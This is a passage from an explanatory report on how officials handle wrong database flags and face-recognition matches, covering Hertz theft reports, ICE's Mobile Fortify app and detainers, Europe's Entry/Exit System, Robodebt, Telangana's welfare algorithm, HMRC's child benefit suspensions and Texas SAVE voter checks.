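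Police may correctly match a rental car's plate to a theft report that should have been withdrawn. In December 2022, Hertz agreed to pay about $168 million to settle 364 claims, most from customers who said the company had falsely reported them or their rental cars to the police. Earlier that year, Stephen Scherr, then its chief executive, had acknowledged that in some cases Hertz had recovered a car and rented it out again without withdrawing the theft report. The next customer could then have a current contract for a car the police still listed as stolen.

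A rental contract does not show that a driver is innocent, because someone who has kept the car for weeks past its return date also has one. The officer has to read the dates and ask whether the customer extended the rental. The officer can also call Hertz, but an employee who looks at the same faulty record may repeat the mistake. A card statement showing that Hertz was still charging for the car would be better evidence, because it comes from the bank.

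In *Pryor v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester* (2011), Pryor was driving a borrowed car that the police database showed as uninsured. He had a valid certificate for his own policy, which also covered him to drive other people's cars with their permission, so the database and the certificate could both be accurate. The police seized the car anyway, and the Court of Appeal in London later held that the seizure was unlawful.

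Britain's motor insurance database lists vehicles and the policies taken out on them. If a driver's policy on one car also covers driving others, the entry for a borrowed car normally doesn't show that, so checking the plate again would have produced the same result. The officer's main task was to read the certificate and, if in doubt, ask the insurer whether the policy was in force and the owner whether Pryor had permission.

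### Which checks would have settled these cases?

The times in this table are rough estimates, and they assume that the officer knows which check to make.

| Case | What the police had or could readily get | Useful check | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killinger | Valid licence, M.E.'s description and the offer of a payslip | Compare him with M.E.'s description, then look at the casino's player records | Under a minute for the comparison, perhaps 10 minutes for the records |
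| Thompson | Bank cards and passport details | Compare his first name and birth date with the watchlist entry, then scan his fingerprints if still in doubt | A few minutes |
| Dillon | His distant home, his denial and the number-plate search | Establish where he was that night from phone, bank or work records | Days, or longer if a company required a court order |
| Osorio | A face match and a known time for the bank visit | Establish where he was when someone presented the cheque | Hours or days |
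| Green | The number plate itself and the colour and make of the car | Read every character of the plate | Seconds |
| Hertz customers | A rental contract | Check its dates and recent payments, then ask Hertz to review the theft report | Minutes, or longer at night |
| Pryor | A valid insurance certificate | Read what it covers, then ring the insurer and the car's owner | Minutes |

The right check is easier to see in hindsight. Jager did not know he was dealing with a lookalike, and an officer who ran every possible check on every driver would keep many people waiting. But the sergeant in San Francisco only had to read the plate in front of him, and comparing eyes and height in Reno required no phone call.

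The checks officers did make often could not have exposed the error. Jager's records check, the San Francisco officers' call to the dispatcher and O'Connell's photo array could each seem to support a wrong flag.

Speed would have mattered less for Dillon and Osorio because their cases were not emergencies on the street. A few days spent checking their whereabouts would have been short compared with the months of prosecution Dillon faced. Delay is risky when a suspect may try to lure another child, but arresting the wrong man also leaves that suspect free.

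### Why the known cases cannot give an error rate

The public knows about these cases because something went wrong and somebody had the means to complain. Killinger paid a lawyer about $1,800 to defend him against the trespassing charge alone. A person who wrongly received a citation might well pay the fine instead, in which case no court would examine the match. The count of 15 wrongful arrests is probably too low, since the list in the *First Amended Complaint* includes neither Killinger nor Osorio.

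Reno may hold some of the missing information. Conneller reports that Killinger has asked a federal judge to make the city name 168 other people whom police cited or took away after face matches at the Peppermill. The city opposes this on privacy grounds and says only 16 of those incidents came before Killinger's arrest. The error rate would be about 0.6% if Killinger's match was the only wrong one among the 169, and higher if the software or the guards misidentified anyone else. Nobody can tell whether they did without comparing the other 168 people with the people the casino had barred.

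Similarly, the Hertz settlement does not show what share of the company's theft reports were false. Hertz disclosed in court that it made more than 3,000 theft reports about customers each year, but the 364 settled claims accumulated over several years and include only people who came forward.

Lawsuits also make documents look more reliable than they are, because a man whose second licence really did come from a corrupt clerk has little reason to sue the officer who caught him. Cases where an officer correctly overrode a match rarely reach court either, because the wrongly flagged person is let go.

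## What happens at borders and in immigration checks?

The police departments that investigated Dillon and Osorio had told their officers to treat a face match only as a lead. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, has reportedly taken nearly the opposite view of matches from its own app. Airport officers and European border guards use similar technology under rules that let a traveller's papers count for more.

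### What an agent sees in Mobile Fortify

ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that staffs the borders, use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people their agents stop. An agent points the phone at a face, and the app runs a one-to-many search against 200 million images, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026), an advisory critical of the app, lists passports, visa applications, border crossings and fast-track travel schemes among the sources of the photographs. The images therefore include many US citizens.

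After a match, the agent can see the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration file number, and whether an immigration judge has ordered them deported. If the face search finds nobody, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search for those instead, according to an internal privacy analysis summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Fingerprints are much better evidence, but in this sequence the agent uses them only when the face search finds nobody, so a false match could end the process before fingerprints are checked.

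The size of the bank makes false matches hard to avoid. If one mismatched pair in a million scored above the threshold, as in the mugshot tests, a search of 200 million images would return about 200 wrong ones on average. For only one search in 100 to return a wrong image, the app would need a false match rate of about one in 20 billion comparisons. ICE can raise the threshold or display only the top result, but if the person is not in the bank, the top result is always somebody else. Agents had used the app about 100,000 times by early 2026, so even one wrong match per 100 searches would have produced about 1,000 wrong matches.

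A correct face match can also mislead, because the agent relies on the matched record for the person's immigration status, and that record may be out of date. A woman who entered on a visa and later became a citizen may match her own visa photograph, while the file still describes her as a foreigner. Scanning her face again would produce the same mistake, but her naturalisation certificate could correct it.

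Officials can learn very little from the absence of a match, because the photo database may not include a citizen who has never held a passport or a migrant who crossed the border unseen. Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes footage of an Oregon raid in which an agent says "Mobile Fortify couldn't find him" about a farm worker whom agents had already restrained.

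### Can a match outweigh a birth certificate?

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, said in October 2025 that ICE officials had called an apparent match in an app used by ICE a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they added that when the app identifies someone as a foreigner, an officer "may ignore" proof of citizenship, even a birth certificate. On this account, ICE permits agents to disregard the certificate but does not order them to. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, carries Thompson's full statement. The statement is one politician's account of what officials told Congress, and a written instruction to agents would be stronger evidence.

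In response to 404 Media's reporting, the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*, it later told The Washington Post that the app operated under "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on data. The department did not explain in either statement what an agent should do with a birth certificate.

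A departmental directive from September 2023 barred officials from taking enforcement action solely on the basis of a face recognition match. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and 24 other groups asked the department whether the directive was still in force (EPIC, 2025). The following February, WIRED reported that the department had removed its department-wide limits on face recognition before it approved the app, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

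ICE's reported position has some merit. A birth certificate has no photograph, so it can prove that someone was born in Ohio but not that the person holding it is the one it names. A driving licence has a photograph but usually does not prove citizenship. In a court filing in December 2025, the department argued that even a REAL ID, a licence that meets federal security standards, was not reliable proof of citizenship, since lawfully present foreigners can also hold one. But a certificate and a photo licence in the same name support each other, and the office that registered the birth can confirm the entry. The weakness of each document is a reason to call that office, but it doesn't make the system's match more reliable.

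In some stops, agents did not consider documents at all. Mubashir Hussen, a US citizen whom agents seized in Minneapolis in December 2025, said that he repeatedly offered to show identification but they wanted to scan his face instead. By his account, they released him only after taking him to a federal building, where he showed them a picture of his passport card. If his account is right, officials eventually accepted his identification, but could have done so where they stopped him. Hussen and two other citizens sued, and the *Hussen PI decision* (2026) records their claims that agents stopped or arrested them without adequate grounds.

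According to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*, a teenager stopped in the Chicago area told agents that he was a citizen but did not have his school ID with him, and one agent asked another, "Can you do facial?" A scan might clear someone without documents faster than a trip to an office would. Scans are most useful when there is no other evidence, although citizens generally do not have to carry proof of citizenship.

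ProPublica counted more than 170 US citizens whom immigration agents had detained between January and October 2025. In many of those cases, according to Common Dreams, agents dismissed genuine proof of citizenship as fake. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, said that no American citizens had been arrested or detained in the deportation campaign. The count contradicts her claim, but it does not show how often Mobile Fortify was involved, since agents can also reject genuine documents without using software.

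The courts have not settled whether agents may rely on the app in this way. Illinois and Chicago complained about mobile face scans in a wider lawsuit against the department, but a federal judge dismissed it on 30 November 2026. Miller (2026) reports in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* that the judge found they had sued too late, after many agents had left the state, and gave them until 1 February to try again. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey and several colleagues introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban ICE and CBP from using face recognition.

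The technology is spreading to officers with less immigration training. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify* that ICE planned to offer an app to potentially more than a thousand agencies, and Anderson (2026) found in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police had access by June. An earlier version for local police showed no biographical details and directed the officer to contact ICE or release the person. Withholding the details protects privacy, but it also prevents an officer from noticing when the birth date on the matched record differs from the one on the licence.

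### Two wrong names in Oregon

On 30 October 2025, immigration officers in Woodburn, Oregon, detained a woman from Mexico identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-. An officer photographed her and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports, based on a CBP official's testimony, that two scans returned two different names, both wrong.

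The app's first search returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not", according to the court opinion quoted in Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. A second search returned someone else. The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, noted that nothing short of fingerprints would have made her identity certain.

The two failures on one woman show that the app can give an agent incompatible answers within a single encounter. They are not enough to establish an error rate, and neither is one false alert at a railway station. The problem showed up on the phone only because the agent scanned her a second time and got a different result.

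The officers had detained her before they scanned her, so the wrong names did not cause the arrest either. They had run the number plate of a van, found that its registered owner was on a target list, and followed it without confirming who was driving. They had come to the area with the help of another app, Elite, which maps people with past contact with the immigration system, including some who have since become citizens. An officer testified that its leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

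Judge Kasubhai found that agents in Oregon had a practice of arresting people without a warrant and without judging whether each person was likely to escape before the agents could get one. His injunction requires that judgement before such an arrest, but does not specify how much a face match should count. The government appealed in April 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

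### Why airports turn back to the passport

CBP developed Mobile Fortify, but it does not treat a face match as definitive in its own checks on travellers. When there is a problem with a match, its officers check other sources, chiefly federally issued identity documents, according to a letter from EPIC that cites an October 2025 CBP rule. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also goes back to the identity document.

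Border officers have an easier task than an ICE agent in a car park, who has no passenger list and often no passport to inspect. At the border, the traveller has usually brought a passport and expects to show it. At many checkpoints the machine compares the traveller's face only with the photograph in the document, and for international flights CBP can compare a passenger with the few hundred people booked on the plane. Both methods avoid most of the false matches that come from searching hundreds of millions of images.

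The typical doubt at an airport is also different. Usually the camera has failed to match a genuine traveller, and the officer resolves the doubt by examining the passport. Thompson described a search that matches someone to a record their papers contradict. The airport practice shows that CBP, the agency behind the app, considers a document a reasonable way to resolve a doubtful result, but not what it would do if a traveller with a sound passport strongly resembled a wanted person.

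### When a jail holds a citizen for ICE

An *immigration detainer* is a request from ICE that a jail hold someone for up to 48 hours after it would otherwise release them, so that agents can take them into custody. It often begins with a database flag. The jail takes fingerprints, which go to the FBI and then to the Department of Homeland Security, and ICE staff look up the person's immigration records. Even if the fingerprints identify the right person, the records may be wrong about that person's citizenship.

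Juan Carlos Lopez-Gomez, a 20-year-old born in Georgia, was in a Florida jail in April 2025 because ICE had asked the jail to hold him. The Florida Phoenix reported that his mother brought his birth certificate to a hearing, where the county judge held it up to the light, saw the watermark and declared it authentic. But the judge said that ICE's request left her no power to release him. He went free that evening, after the case attracted public attention. The department blamed him for the arrest, saying he had told an officer he was in the country illegally.

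EPIC cites this case as a warning about face recognition because ICE had claimed that he could be deported "based on biometric confirmation of his identity". That is close to the standard wording on the detainer form, which pairs biometric confirmation with a check of federal databases. The biometric is commonly a fingerprint, so the phrase does not establish that anyone scanned his face. ICE may have matched his fingerprints correctly and still been wrong that he was deportable.

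*Gonzalez v. ICE* was the fullest test of the databases ICE used to issue detainers. Gerardo Gonzalez was born in California, but when Los Angeles police arrested him in 2012, an ICE record wrongly gave his birthplace as Mexico. ICE issued a detainer and cancelled it only after he sued. Staff at an ICE centre in California were issuing detainers after searching these databases, generally without interviewing the person.

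No federal database lists every American citizen. The staff therefore had to infer that someone was not a citizen, for instance from a foreign birthplace and the lack of a naturalisation record. That inference fails for people who became citizens automatically as children when a parent naturalised, since many of them never applied for a certificate of their own. (Benefits offices face related gaps when they use SAVE, a federal service for checking immigration status.)

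In 2019, after a trial, the federal judge André Birotte found the databases too incomplete and error-prone to provide probable cause, the level of evidence an arrest requires. He barred the centre from issuing detainers based on database searches alone. Figures from the case covered 12,797 detainers issued between May 2015 and February 2016. ICE lifted 771 of them, about 6%, because the person was a citizen or otherwise not deportable, including 42 people it identified as citizens. The true share of wrong flags could be higher, because ICE lifted a detainer for this reason only when somebody discovered the mistake.

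An appeals court threw out Birotte's order in September 2020. It held that he had not analysed the databases' reliability correctly and that the evidence did not support some of his key findings. It sent the question back to him without finding that the databases were reliable. The parties later settled, so the case never produced a final ruling on how many errors make a database too unreliable to justify holding someone. The 771 lifted detainers are still good evidence that ICE should look at a birth certificate when a prisoner offers one.

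In 2018, Peter Sean Brown, who was born in Philadelphia, was in a jail in the Florida Keys when ICE asked the sheriff to hold him as a deportable Jamaican. According to the lawsuit he brought with the ACLU, he told the jail's staff repeatedly that he was a citizen and offered to produce his birth certificate, but they kept him for ICE. Agents at a detention centre near Miami finally looked at a copy that a friend had sent, and released him. The jail's staff may have disregarded his offer because they regarded citizenship as ICE's business.

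Proof of citizenship is sometimes in another person's file. ICE held Davino Watson, a New Yorker, for about three and a half years from 2008, although he had become a citizen as a teenager when his father naturalised. He told the officers this and gave them the name and telephone number of his father, Hopeton Watson. They found the file of a different Hopeton Watson, who lived in Connecticut and had no son called Davino. A call to the father or a second look at the address would have exposed the error, without anyone having to judge whether a document was forged.

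### When Europe's border system has no record of an exit

Europe's Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps with a computer record for most non-EU visitors making short stays in the Schengen area, the 29 European countries that share an external border. The record holds passport details, a facial image, fingerprints for most travellers, and the date and place of each crossing. Countries began introducing it in stages on 12 October 2025, with full operation due on 10 April 2026.

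Visitors may generally stay for 90 days in any 180-day period. Under the regulation that created the system, a calculator works out how many days a traveller has left. If the permitted stay ends and no exit has been recorded, the system automatically adds the traveller to a list of people identified as overstayers. The flag shows only that the record of an exit is missing, and the traveller may have left.

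Suppose a visitor enters on 1 May and flies home on 20 May, but nobody records the departure. The 90th day is 29 July, after which the system lists her as an overstayer. She returns on 10 September. She has spent 20 days in the area during the 180 days up to and including that date, so she has 70 left, but the guard's screen shows her May visit as still open. Taking her fingerprints again would confirm that the record is hers but would not correct it.

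An exit can go unrecorded because of an outage or a guard's mistake. A visitor with two nationalities might enter on an American passport and leave on an Irish one, so the entry has no matching exit. Someone who obtains a residence permit during a visit may lawfully stay.

European law lets travellers contest a flag with documents. Under the Schengen Borders Code, the rulebook for border guards in the Schengen area, officials *may* presume that someone with no recorded exit has overstayed. The traveller can rebut that presumption "by any means" with credible evidence, such as transport tickets or proof of presence outside the area. If officials accept the evidence, they must correct the record. They must not apply the presumption to anyone who credibly shows a residence permit, a long-stay visa or a right of free movement under EU law.

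The code leaves officials to decide what is credible, and some proofs are stronger than others. A used boarding pass is better evidence of travel than a ticket, which shows only that somebody booked a flight. An entry stamp from the home country is stronger still, because another government's border officer made it when the traveller arrived. Card payments at a supermarket back home help less, since a relative could have used the card. The visitor in the example could clear her name in minutes with a home-country stamp dated 20 May, but a traveller whose country no longer stamps its own citizens' passports would need other papers.

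While the new system was being introduced, guards kept stamping passports. If a visitor entered through an airport that used the system and left through one that did not yet record everybody, the exit stamp could show a departure missing from the database. Travellers lose that safeguard when stamping stops. In December 2025 ACI Europe, the airports' trade association, reported regular outages and long queues. An outage need not create a false overstay, because border guards have fallback procedures, including stamping by hand. Complaints are a poor guide to how many records are wrong, because passengers notice a queue at once but may not discover a missing exit until their next trip.

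### Passports that their owners have found again

If a traveller reports a passport lost, then finds it and takes it to the airport, the flag against it is still correct even though the passport is genuine and belongs to them. The US State Department and the British Passport Office both cancel a passport once its owner reports it lost, and neither will make it valid again if it is found. An officer would be making a mistake if they let the traveller use it because the photograph matched.

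The officer would also be wrong to infer that the traveller was a thief. Officers are supposed to confirm a hit in INTERPOL's database with the country that issued the passport before they act on it. That country can tell them who reported the loss, and its photograph of the owner can help them check whether the traveller is that person. An honest owner may still miss the flight and need a replacement passport, but the officer has no reason to arrest them.

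## What happens in benefits offices?

A traveller whose exit is missing from Europe's border records can show a boarding pass to an official in person, but benefit claimants usually learn about a flag from a letter, sometimes after their payments have stopped. The agency has found a mismatch between two sets of records and gives them a few weeks to explain it. If they don't reply, staff often treat the flag as correct, which in practice moves the burden of proof from the agency to the claimant.

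Claimants find it hardest to prove that something did not happen. A payslip shows that someone earned money in a particular fortnight, but few people keep a document showing that they earned nothing, own no car or never left the country. The agency or another government office may already hold a record that would settle the matter.

### How Robodebt turned a year's wages into a debt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services looked for past overpayments by comparing benefit claimants' reported earnings with their tax records, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The department therefore divided each total equally among the fortnights it covered, a method called *income averaging*.

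Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for 13 fortnights with no income. The tax record correctly shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 for which the claimant truthfully reported no income. The table uses a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

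| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | None claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

The apparent debt over 13 fortnights is A$5,850, although the claimant owes nothing. Payslips from the months in work would disprove the debt, because they add up to A$26,000, so none of the wages in the tax record can belong to the months on benefits.

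Averaging does no harm if someone earned the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the Royal Commission into the scheme, explained in Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Some claimants had under-reported their income, and a mismatch with the tax record was a fair reason to ask about their earnings, but the average could not show how much anyone owed.

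The department could have asked employers for pay records, as its staff had often done before. Under Robodebt, it mostly left claimants to get the records themselves. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, gave no phone number. The letters told people to check the tax office's figures and submit payslips and bank statements online. People often could not resolve the problem by phone or at an office of Centrelink, the department's benefits service. The department hired short-term staff to handle the enquiries, but they lacked the necessary expertise.

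The Royal Commission also received evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts unless the claimant provided payslips or bank statements. These could be hard to find because the scheme covered years as far back as 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Someone who received a letter in late 2016 might have needed payslips more than five years old from an employer that had since closed.

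Even claimants who had the papers did not always succeed in disputing a debt. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2022) quotes a shift worker in youth care who told a parliamentary committee that Centrelink had told them to guess each fortnight's earnings. Centrelink later raised a large debt, and the worker gave it some payslips, "but that didn't change a thing". Part of the debt may have been real, since the worker had been guessing, but staff needed those payslips to work out how much.

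Some staff objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Royal Commission that in 2017 she had warned senior officials that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe.

The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), or about A$2,000 each on average. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 gave the same number for people who had paid, and said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people.

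The remedy came through the courts. Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019 instead of using Centrelink's complaints process, and the government dropped her debt. She told the Royal Commission years later that she still did not know how or why the debt had arisen. In November 2019 the department stopped basing debts only on averaging, and the government conceded in another claimant's case that such a debt was unlawful. It later refunded the money it had collected, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

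Under Robodebt, an official might eventually read a claimant's payslips, but the MiDAS system that Michigan's unemployment agency used between 2013 and 2015 could issue a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. Like Robodebt, it spread wages over weeks in which people had not earned them. MiDAS sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked, and could record fraud automatically if nobody answered within ten days. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

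In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court cited a state review of about 22,000 of these findings, which concluded that about 93% did not involve fraud. Some people in that 93% may still have been overpaid by mistake, so the share who owed nothing may be lower.

### A rickshaw puller and another man's car

In Telangana, a state in southern India, officials could overrule Samagra Vedika, a system they use to assess who qualifies for welfare, such as subsidised food. The system gathers records from several sources, including car ownership, and links them to individuals. Amnesty International (2024) raised concerns about it after reports that it had attributed assets to the wrong people.

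According to Pulitzer Center, Samagra Vedika wrongly matched Bismillah Bee's late husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. Bee has waited more than seven years for her rations.

SQ Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, the state capital, told The Siasat Daily for *Hyderabad cancelled ration cards from 2016 to be reverified* that such mistakes happen when two men in the same locality have the same name and the algorithm treats them as one person. Bee could not produce a certificate that her husband had no car. But an Indian vehicle registration normally includes the owner's name and address and the name of a parent or spouse. An official with access to that record could have compared it with the family's papers in minutes. A home visit would have provided more independent evidence, although a car can be parked elsewhere.

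Officials who rejected the system's prediction had to give reasons and evidence, but those who accepted it didn't have to explain why they thought the family owned the car. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that officials eventually accepted that the system was wrong in Bee's case, but then gave another reason to refuse her food.

It is hard to say how many families lost food because of the system. Pulitzer Center reports that Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Other reports put the number of cancelled cards at up to 2.1 million. These totals include cards the state was right to cancel, such as duplicates.

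The 1.86 million cancellations also seem to include many that had nothing to do with Samagra Vedika. According to a government affidavit cited in The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown*, the state deleted 1.171 million cards in 2014 alone. If the 1.86 million includes these, only about 690,000 cancellations came later. The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) attributes about 2 million deletions since 2016 to the technology, which is hard to reconcile with the affidavit.

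Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reports that in April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to carry out field checks on all ration cards cancelled under a 2016 directive and to deal quickly with cardholders' complaints. By July 2022, officials had processed 205,734 applications for a new check and found 15,471 applicants eligible, or about 7.5%, according to Al Jazeera's January 2024 investigation.

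The share among all cancelled cards could be higher or lower. People who knew they were eligible had more reason to apply, but some families may have moved away or given up after several years without a card. In January 2024 the state was still using Samagra Vedika to assess new applications.

### Why Britain stopped paying families who had never left

HMRC, Britain's tax authority, also pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad are usually no longer entitled to it, but some don't tell HMRC they have left. In 2025 HMRC used Home Office travel records to look for them and suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

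Most of the records came from details that airlines collect before a flight, so they included people who had booked a trip but not taken it. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC used only flight data, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry or train, or across the Irish land border, could also appear to have emigrated. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived without further enquiries.

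HMRC acted on that warning in a 2024 pilot. Experienced staff first looked up each flagged parent in PAYE, HMRC's own payroll tax records. If an employer in Britain had kept paying wages during the supposed absence, the parent had probably not emigrated. This check removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible.

For the larger rollout in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The search also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC discovered only after the rollout had begun. As a result, it questioned some parents about absences from before their child was born.

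HMRC told the auditors that it did not automate these decisions. Its staff suspended the payments and later judged the evidence. But before suspending the payments, they had not looked at the payroll record, which HMRC already held and which could have shown that the flag was wrong.

HMRC gave parents a month to prove they lived in Britain. It asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from a doctor. If the trip was to most other European countries, as it probably was for the majority of parents, HMRC sent a 14-page form with more than 70 questions.

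A parent who had never boarded the plane had no return ticket to send. Bank statements showing regular purchases in Britain would have been good evidence, though not conclusive. A school letter was better evidence of where the child was than of where the parent was. While gathering these papers, a family with two children went without about £45 a week at 2026–27 rates.

As calls and press reports increased in October 2025, HMRC reversed its approach. It trained the new staff to do a simpler payroll check, and by mid-November it had used that check to restore 5,327 payments. Other parents could confirm by phone that they were eligible, without sending papers. The simpler check was less thorough and tended to favour the claimant, but staff learned it within weeks.

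HMRC's chief executive told a parliamentary committee that, by 27 July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and confirmed 14,400 of the claimants (61%) as eligible (Marks, 2026). The other 9,300 had received money they were not entitled to, and HMRC put the savings at about £60 million. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants, which appears to exclude those whom the payroll check cleared.

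An error rate calculated too early would have been badly misleading. About 93% of the cases closed by the end of December 2025 concerned eligible parents, and many of those cases were quick to clear by phone or through payroll records. HMRC closed most of the ineligible cases in January and February.

The final figures are not exact either. HMRC stopped paying parents who never answered, and some of them may have been eligible. The number it counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, as some parents successfully asked it to reconsider. But some ineligible parents may have kept their money by giving false answers over the phone.

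The flags were much less reliable in Northern Ireland, where people often travel through the Republic of Ireland. HMRC investigated 826 claimants there, and 744 of them (90%) were eligible. A caseworker who knew this could reasonably have given a missing return flight much less weight for a claimant in Belfast than for one in Birmingham.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 and again checks payroll records first. It now gives parents a month to reply before suspending payments, and asks only for travel evidence and bank statements. It has added ferry and Channel Tunnel records and no longer pursues people in Northern Ireland over trips to the Republic. By late July, almost half of about 650 closed cases had turned out to be ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. That share may change because most of the almost 4,100 new enquiries were still unresolved.

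HMRC backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had also paid 51 claimants from the first rollout a total of £3,200 in compensation.

### When local officials checked their own files

SAVE, the US immigration-status check, was once mostly a tool for benefits offices. The Social Security Act bars states from delaying or cutting an immigrant's benefits over immigration status while they check the documents that person has presented. This rule covers programmes including Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

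In 2025 the Trump administration expanded SAVE so that states could search for non-citizens on entire voter rolls. The best evidence of how local staff handle its flags therefore comes from election offices. The new version first checks citizenship data from the Social Security Administration. Immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the agency may never update their record. If that record shows that someone is not a citizen, SAVE searches other databases but sometimes fails to find the person's newer records. A federal official said that his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks, according to The Texas Tribune, which investigated SAVE with ProPublica.

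In November 2025 Missouri told counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before the flags were checked. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, received a list of 74 names and looked up their registration forms. The second person's form was unusually strong evidence of citizenship because it had the initials of one of her staff, who had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony.

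Other clerks recognised neighbours and colleagues on their lists. The election board in the city of St Louis did not change the status of its flagged voters, on its lawyer's advice. About 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state House to complain about the tool. In January the state sent out corrected lists. Boone County's list fell from 74 names to 33, and the list for St Louis County, which is separate from the city, fell from 691 to 133. Lennon said she would not remove anyone from the rolls purely because SAVE had flagged them.

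In Texas, SAVE flagged 2,724 of more than 18 million registered voters, and the state left the counties to investigate. Many counties sent letters demanding proof of citizenship, and they could cancel the registration of a voter who did not reply within 30 days. Nel, who received a letter, told NPR, "I was confused because I have a passport" (Michigan Public, *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*, 2025).

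The government sometimes already had proof of citizenship on file. The Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, requires this proof from people who register to vote through its offices. The Texas Tribune reported that at least 193 of the 565 flagged voters in seven counties had registered that way. The state had not checked the department's records before it sent out the lists, and several county officials said they hadn't thought to ask for those records.

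Those who did ask sometimes got a quick answer. The department had proof of citizenship for three of nine flagged voters in Potter County and 11 of 97 in Travis County. Celia Israel, who runs voter registration in Travis County, said SAVE "has proven to be inaccurate" and asked why she would rely on it.

Denton County's files showed that SAVE was wrong about some voters and right about others. Of 84 people it flagged there, 12 proved they were citizens. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not, and election workers had registered them by mistake. The office could not establish the status of the remaining 58. Frank Phillips, the county's election administrator, removed those who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed, although he suspected most of the people on the list were citizens.

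In May 2026, the state asked the licensing department to check all 2,724 names, after voters and campaign groups sued the state for not doing so. The department took about six weeks. The state then told counties to reinstate anyone whose proof was on file, without making them send it again, according to The Texas Tribune.

Christina Adkins, the state's elections director, said that most of SAVE's data agreed with the department's. That agreement is limited support for the flags, because someone who showed a green card to get a licence and later became a citizen may be listed as a non-citizen in both. A copy of a passport or naturalisation certificate in the licence file is good evidence against a flag, but an old green card does little to confirm one.

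Contreras (2026) reports in *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* that by September Texas had confirmed nearly 600 flagged voters as citizens and referred 117 people for investigation, and that state and federal authorities announced charges against seven. If all the confirmed citizens came from the original list, at least 22% of the flags were wrong. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) describes an examination of SAVE that also put the share at 22%.

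SAVE wrongly flagged only about 33 people per million registered voters in Texas. But a large share of its flags were still false because, as with the cameras at London's stations, few of the people it checked should have been flagged.

Local officials may get fewer of these flags in future. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expanded version of SAVE for violating privacy and voting rights, although another judge ordered the government to restore access for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio. Neither ruling stops Texas from investigating the voters it has already flagged.

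## What do insurance reviewers do when a model contradicts the file?

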